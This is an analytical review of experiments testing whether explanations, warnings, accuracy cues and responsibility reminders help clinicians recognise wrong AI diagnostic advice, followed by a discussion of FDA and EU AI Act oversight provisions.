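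To test whether an explanation, warning or accuracy cue helps clinicians tell correct advice from incorrect advice, an experiment must include both kinds of advice, each with and without the remedy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases with correct advice. Its explanations may have helped clinicians recognize correct advice, or they may have made any advice more persuasive.

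### Heatmaps from a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested explanations of predictions from standard and deliberately biased AI models. They showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that influenced each prediction.

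| Condition | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model, explained | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model, explained | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm. A partial benefit is still possible, but even the upper end of the interval would recover only about two-thirds of the 11.3 points lost.

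The result is surprising because the explanation sometimes exposed the model's flaw. According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), the biased model tended to predict heart failure in overweight patients, and the explanation highlighted their body fat. Doctors check the heart and lungs on an X-ray for signs of heart failure, so the highlighting gave them a reason to distrust the prediction. Some may not have looked closely at the highlighting, and others may have accepted it because obesity raises the risk of heart failure.

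### Heatmaps on mammograms

Pesapane and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger benefit in *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, published in *European Radiology*. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with an AI's recommended category, then with the category and a heatmap. The researchers had moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category without telling the radiologists.

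When the AI's recommendation came first, readers followed the AI's altered category in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. When readers judged the mammogram first, they changed a correct category to the altered one in 33.9% of readings without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. The adjusted odds ratios were 0.56 and 0.61, compared with about 0.4 for both from the raw counts, so the true reduction may be less than half.

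These results cover only wrong advice. In cases where the AI's recommendation was unaltered, accuracy rose from 86.2% when readers worked alone to 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps. Readers evidently still benefited from good advice, but we would need the accuracy figure for AI advice without heatmaps to tell whether the heatmaps made them accept less of it.

The heatmap session also always came last, as the session with boxes did in Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment. By then the readers had seen every mammogram twice and received 60 altered recommendations, so practice and growing distrust of the AI could explain part of the improvement.

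The source of the errors may matter even more. In Jabbour's experiment, the model itself was biased, and the heatmap showed the features behind its bad prediction. Pesapane and colleagues changed the recommendation after the AI had produced it. If the heatmap still reflected the AI's original reading, readers could have noticed that it didn't match the altered category. They can't notice such a mismatch when the model itself is wrong, because the heatmap and the prediction come from the same faulty reading.

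Another experiment with the same three steps found little benefit from adding a heatmap. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes how 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant. The heatmap could have improved accuracy when the AI was wrong and reduced it when the AI was right, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged.

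### Explanations written by GPT-4

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats of GPT-4 advice on 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and a scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

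Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists detect GPT-4's errors. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, with a range where the rate depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

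| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists agreed when it was right | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning easily meets the criterion when compared with the list, but it did not reduce acceptance of wrong advice when compared with the bare diagnosis. Radiologists still did better with the reasoning because they accepted right advice more often, and because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. These gains don't show that reasoning protects radiologists from the model's mistakes.

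Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the quality of the advice. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, reasoning still outperformed both other formats. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. The percentages imply that only eight cases remained, and the high scores suggest that GPT-4 was right in nearly all of them, so they provide little evidence about how radiologists handle bad advice.

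The list's poor result is unexpected, since doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can seem complete and discourage readers from thinking of a sixth. But the wrong answers also differed between formats. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning, and the errors at the top of the list may have been more tempting.

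### What makes an explanation checkable

A clinician can use an explanation to catch errors only if it tends to look different when the tool is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a heatmap highlights the lungs in 90% of a model's correct predictions of pneumonia and 85% of its incorrect ones. As evidence that the prediction is right, highlighted lungs have a likelihood ratio of 90/85, or about 1.06, so they should hardly change the clinician's mind, however convincing they look. If another model often relies on body fat when it errs, its heatmap might miss the lungs in 60% of incorrect predictions and 10% of correct ones. A heatmap that misses the lungs would then have a likelihood ratio of 1/6, which is strong evidence against the prediction.

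The clinician also needs something to check the explanation against. If a language model cites a high potassium level as the reason for a diagnosis, she can look up the blood result. A heatmap marks an area of the image but doesn't identify what the model found there. In Pesapane's experiment, the recommendations were wrong by one category, and a highlighted lump could fit either the right category or the one next to it. This is another reason to suspect that the heatmaps helped in some other way, perhaps by making readers look again.

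Written reasoning can also hide a flaw that a heatmap would reveal. If a language model had learned to link body weight with heart failure, like the model in Jabbour's experiment, its explanation might cite swollen ankles and omit weight. Sound reasoning can still help a doctor who checks it against the patient.

Errors in GPT-4's step-by-step explanations did not make radiologists more cautious about accepting its correct diagnoses. They agreed with a correct diagnosis in 90.8% of cases when the explanation was also correct and in 94.0% when it contained errors. This is some evidence that they did not check the reasoning closely, although they may have recognized the diagnosis themselves and ignored the explanation.

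In a study of genetic syndromes, which doctors can sometimes recognize from a patient's face, *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* found that participants' confidence changed more in the right direction when the AI's advice came with explanations. When the AI was wrong, participants' confidence fell by 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without. When it was right, confidence rose by 0.409 with explanations and 0.296 without. The standard errors were large, so this is only weak evidence that the explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad.

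In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe the effects of explanations on reliance as mixed and inconsistent across studies. They argue that it is too narrow to study only whether clinicians accept or reject a recommendation. In their study, 25 physicians thought aloud while planning treatment for sepsis, and information from the AI also led them to consider alternatives or resolve contradictions in the case. An explanation could help in these ways without making clinicians better at spotting wrong advice.

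### A benchmark score and a traffic light

A hospital can also tell clinicians how far to trust a recommendation. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one such cue. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. The cue combined ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark with a colour-coded, traffic-light accuracy rating for each case, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

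Physicians who saw the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial of AI-trained physicians, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points, so a gain of this size would be valuable.

The average combines sound and flawed recommendations, so it can't show whether the cue meets the criterion. If the cue had no effect on the three sound vignettes, it raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. But a gain of 18.2 points on the flawed vignettes and a loss of 3 on the sound ones would give the same average. If the tool were wrong in 5% of cases instead of half, those changes would lower the overall score by about 2 points.

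The benchmark figure is itself an anchor, and the registry summary on DecenTrialz calls this part of the cue "baseline accuracy anchoring". An accurate figure is also relevant information, so a physician can sensibly start from it if her patients resemble the benchmark cases. In this trial they did not, because the researchers had planted errors in half of the recommendations. A benchmark score of 90%, for example, would have encouraged far too much trust. The benefit therefore probably came from the traffic light, but every physician in the treatment group saw both parts of the cue, so their effects can't be separated.

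Physicians also have to decide how far to trust the light. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. When half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, a recommendation with a red light has an 89% chance of being wrong. When only 10% are wrong, that chance falls to 47%, so a physician who had learned to reject every recommendation with a red light would reject more right recommendations than wrong ones.

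A green light beside wrong advice could do more damage than the advice alone, because it would remove the doubt that might have led the doctor to check. This is most likely when the three rating models make the same mistake as ChatGPT. The models may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted into otherwise good advice, but miss one that language models tend to make. If the light turned red for only 30% of such errors, the other 70% would reach the doctor with a green or amber light. To measure this risk, researchers would need to include errors that language models make on their own and some deliberately misleading lights.

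### Warnings about AI in general

A general warning carries less information than a traffic-light cue because it is the same for every patient. A doctor who responds by trusting all advice a little less changes only her cut-off for accepting it. The warning can improve her judgement of which advice to accept only if it makes her examine the cases more closely. The strong warning in Kunar and Watson's experiments may have done this, but it also told participants to ignore the tool.

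In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested milder messages in a pilot study. Three groups of radiologists watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls or both, and a fourth group watched none. All four groups then classified mammograms using AI suggestions that came with two kinds of explanation, a heatmap and a set of case attributes such as the shape of a lump and the patient's age. In a companion experiment without videos, other radiologists received no explanation, the heatmap alone or both explanations.

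Across the two experiments, 92 radiologists classified both breasts in 15 examinations. The AI suggestion was wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts, usually by one category. Radiologists followed the suggestions whether they were right or wrong, and neither the videos nor the explanations changed this much.

The pilot could have missed a moderate effect. If its 92 radiologists were divided evenly, each group had about 13, and each radiologist saw only eight wrong suggestions. Participants also had to click a button to see the heatmaps, which a senior radiologist had drawn by hand, so the heatmaps did not show how any real model reached its answer. The experiments are stronger evidence that a short video helps little than that clinicians' attitudes never matter.

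### Reminders of who is responsible

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammography experiment with planted AI categories, has suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions. Liu and Wu (2026) tested several ways of doing this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. Their analysis covered 96 physicians in China, 24 in each of four groups, who each diagnosed ten vignettes based on medical licensing questions. After giving a first diagnosis, the physicians saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons and could revise their answer if the two differed.

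One group read that the physician bore full responsibility for the diagnosis, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. A third group, assigned "dynamic" responsibility, saw reminders of accountability when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received no such message.

| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
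|---|---|---|
| No message | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The dynamic responsibility message raised accuracy by 12.5 points compared with no message (interval 4.3 to 20.7), while the full responsibility message made almost no difference. Accuracy fell with the equal responsibility message, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility may have made physicians less careful, though they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

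Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups revised their diagnoses at similar rates, and more often than the other two groups. Since the advice was meant to be the same, the dynamic group seems to have been better at choosing when to revise. But the published results don't separate correct advice from incorrect advice. If GPT-5.2 answered most of these licensing questions correctly, as expected, revising more often should have helped both groups, and over-reliance can't easily explain why the equal group did so badly.

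The confidence measure is also weaker evidence than it seems. A gap as small as 0.040 almost certainly comes from comparing each physician's average confidence with her overall accuracy. A physician who was 70% confident in every case and right in 70% of them would have a gap of zero, even if she could not tell which of her answers were wrong.

The dynamic reminder differed from the others in timing as well as content, so a message such as "you and the tool disagree, please check again" might work equally well without mentioning responsibility. It would also burden physicians less than a warning on every case, because it would appear only when they and the tool disagreed. Liu and Wu acknowledge that physicians might ignore the reminders over time.

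### What ophthalmologists thought of three remedies

Remedies that add steps have to fit into a clinician's working day. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) studied ophthalmologists at a Danish hospital who used an AI system to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The researchers built a prototype with three remedies for anchoring, taken from research on cognitive bias, and asked six ophthalmologists for their views. "Hear the story first" delays the AI's assessment until the doctor has considered the case. With "decision justification", the doctor gives reasons for her conclusion, and with "consider the opposite", she looks for reasons it might be wrong.

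The ophthalmologists recognized the danger of anchoring but disagreed about whether the remedies would make them more accurate. Some thought their accuracy could not improve. They expected the extra steps to help them stay focused through the day and to be most useful in complex cases. Many also worried about how long the steps would take. In 2018, Denmark had 383 ophthalmologists for nearly 700,000 patients, or about 1,800 each. If each patient came once a year, an extra 30 seconds per visit would take each ophthalmologist about 15 hours a year.

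These are opinions about a prototype, and the study did not measure whether any remedy reduced errors. The ophthalmologists' confidence in their own accuracy is weak evidence that they don't need help, since people are often unaware of their biases. Their objection to the extra time is more persuasive, because doctors in a hurry can click through a required step without thinking.

The interviews also showed that some users misjudged what the system could do. It looked only for diabetic retinopathy, so a doctor who takes a clear result to mean a healthy eye could miss glaucoma or a tumour. None of the three remedies directly addresses this misunderstanding. A plain statement of what the tool does not check could help more here than a general warning about bias.

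### Regulations that rely on awareness

In the United States, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. In its 2022 guidance on this exemption, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered automation bias more likely when software gives a single answer instead of several options, and when a decision is urgent. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its position on single recommendations where only one option is clinically appropriate.

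FDA guidance has also highlighted the value of explanations, according to Healthcare Dive. Jabbour's results give reason to doubt that approach, although software that analyses X-rays doesn't qualify for the exemption. In Spitzer's study, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong first choice far more often when it headed a list of five, which conflicts with the idea that several options are safer than one.

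Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. Once these duties apply, providers will have to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. These requirements go beyond awareness, but oversight still depends heavily on what an individual user notices.

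The evidence doesn't support relying on user awareness as the main protection. Physicians in the 2025 trial had twenty hours of AI training, but flawed recommendations still made them less accurate. Bach and colleagues cite another trial in which medical students who learned strategies for countering their own biases made no fewer diagnostic errors than untrained students. Both trials tested general training in AI or bias, which still leaves clinicians to work out which recommendations are wrong.

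Clinicians may also fail to notice when a tool gets worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 participants worked with an AI whose reliability declined over four blocks of cases. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned the decline without prompting, and 37.5% reported it when researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Participants' average trust in the AI did fall, from 3.40 to 3.03, so some may have reacted to the errors without identifying the cause.

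Half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's recommendation. As the AI got worse, their confidence in these unaided judgements fell, although their unaided performance did not. Clinicians who lose confidence may be less willing to overrule the tool when it most needs correcting. Hospitals can detect a tool's decline sooner by regularly comparing its output with confirmed diagnoses, and can then tell clinicians which kinds of patients it is getting wrong.
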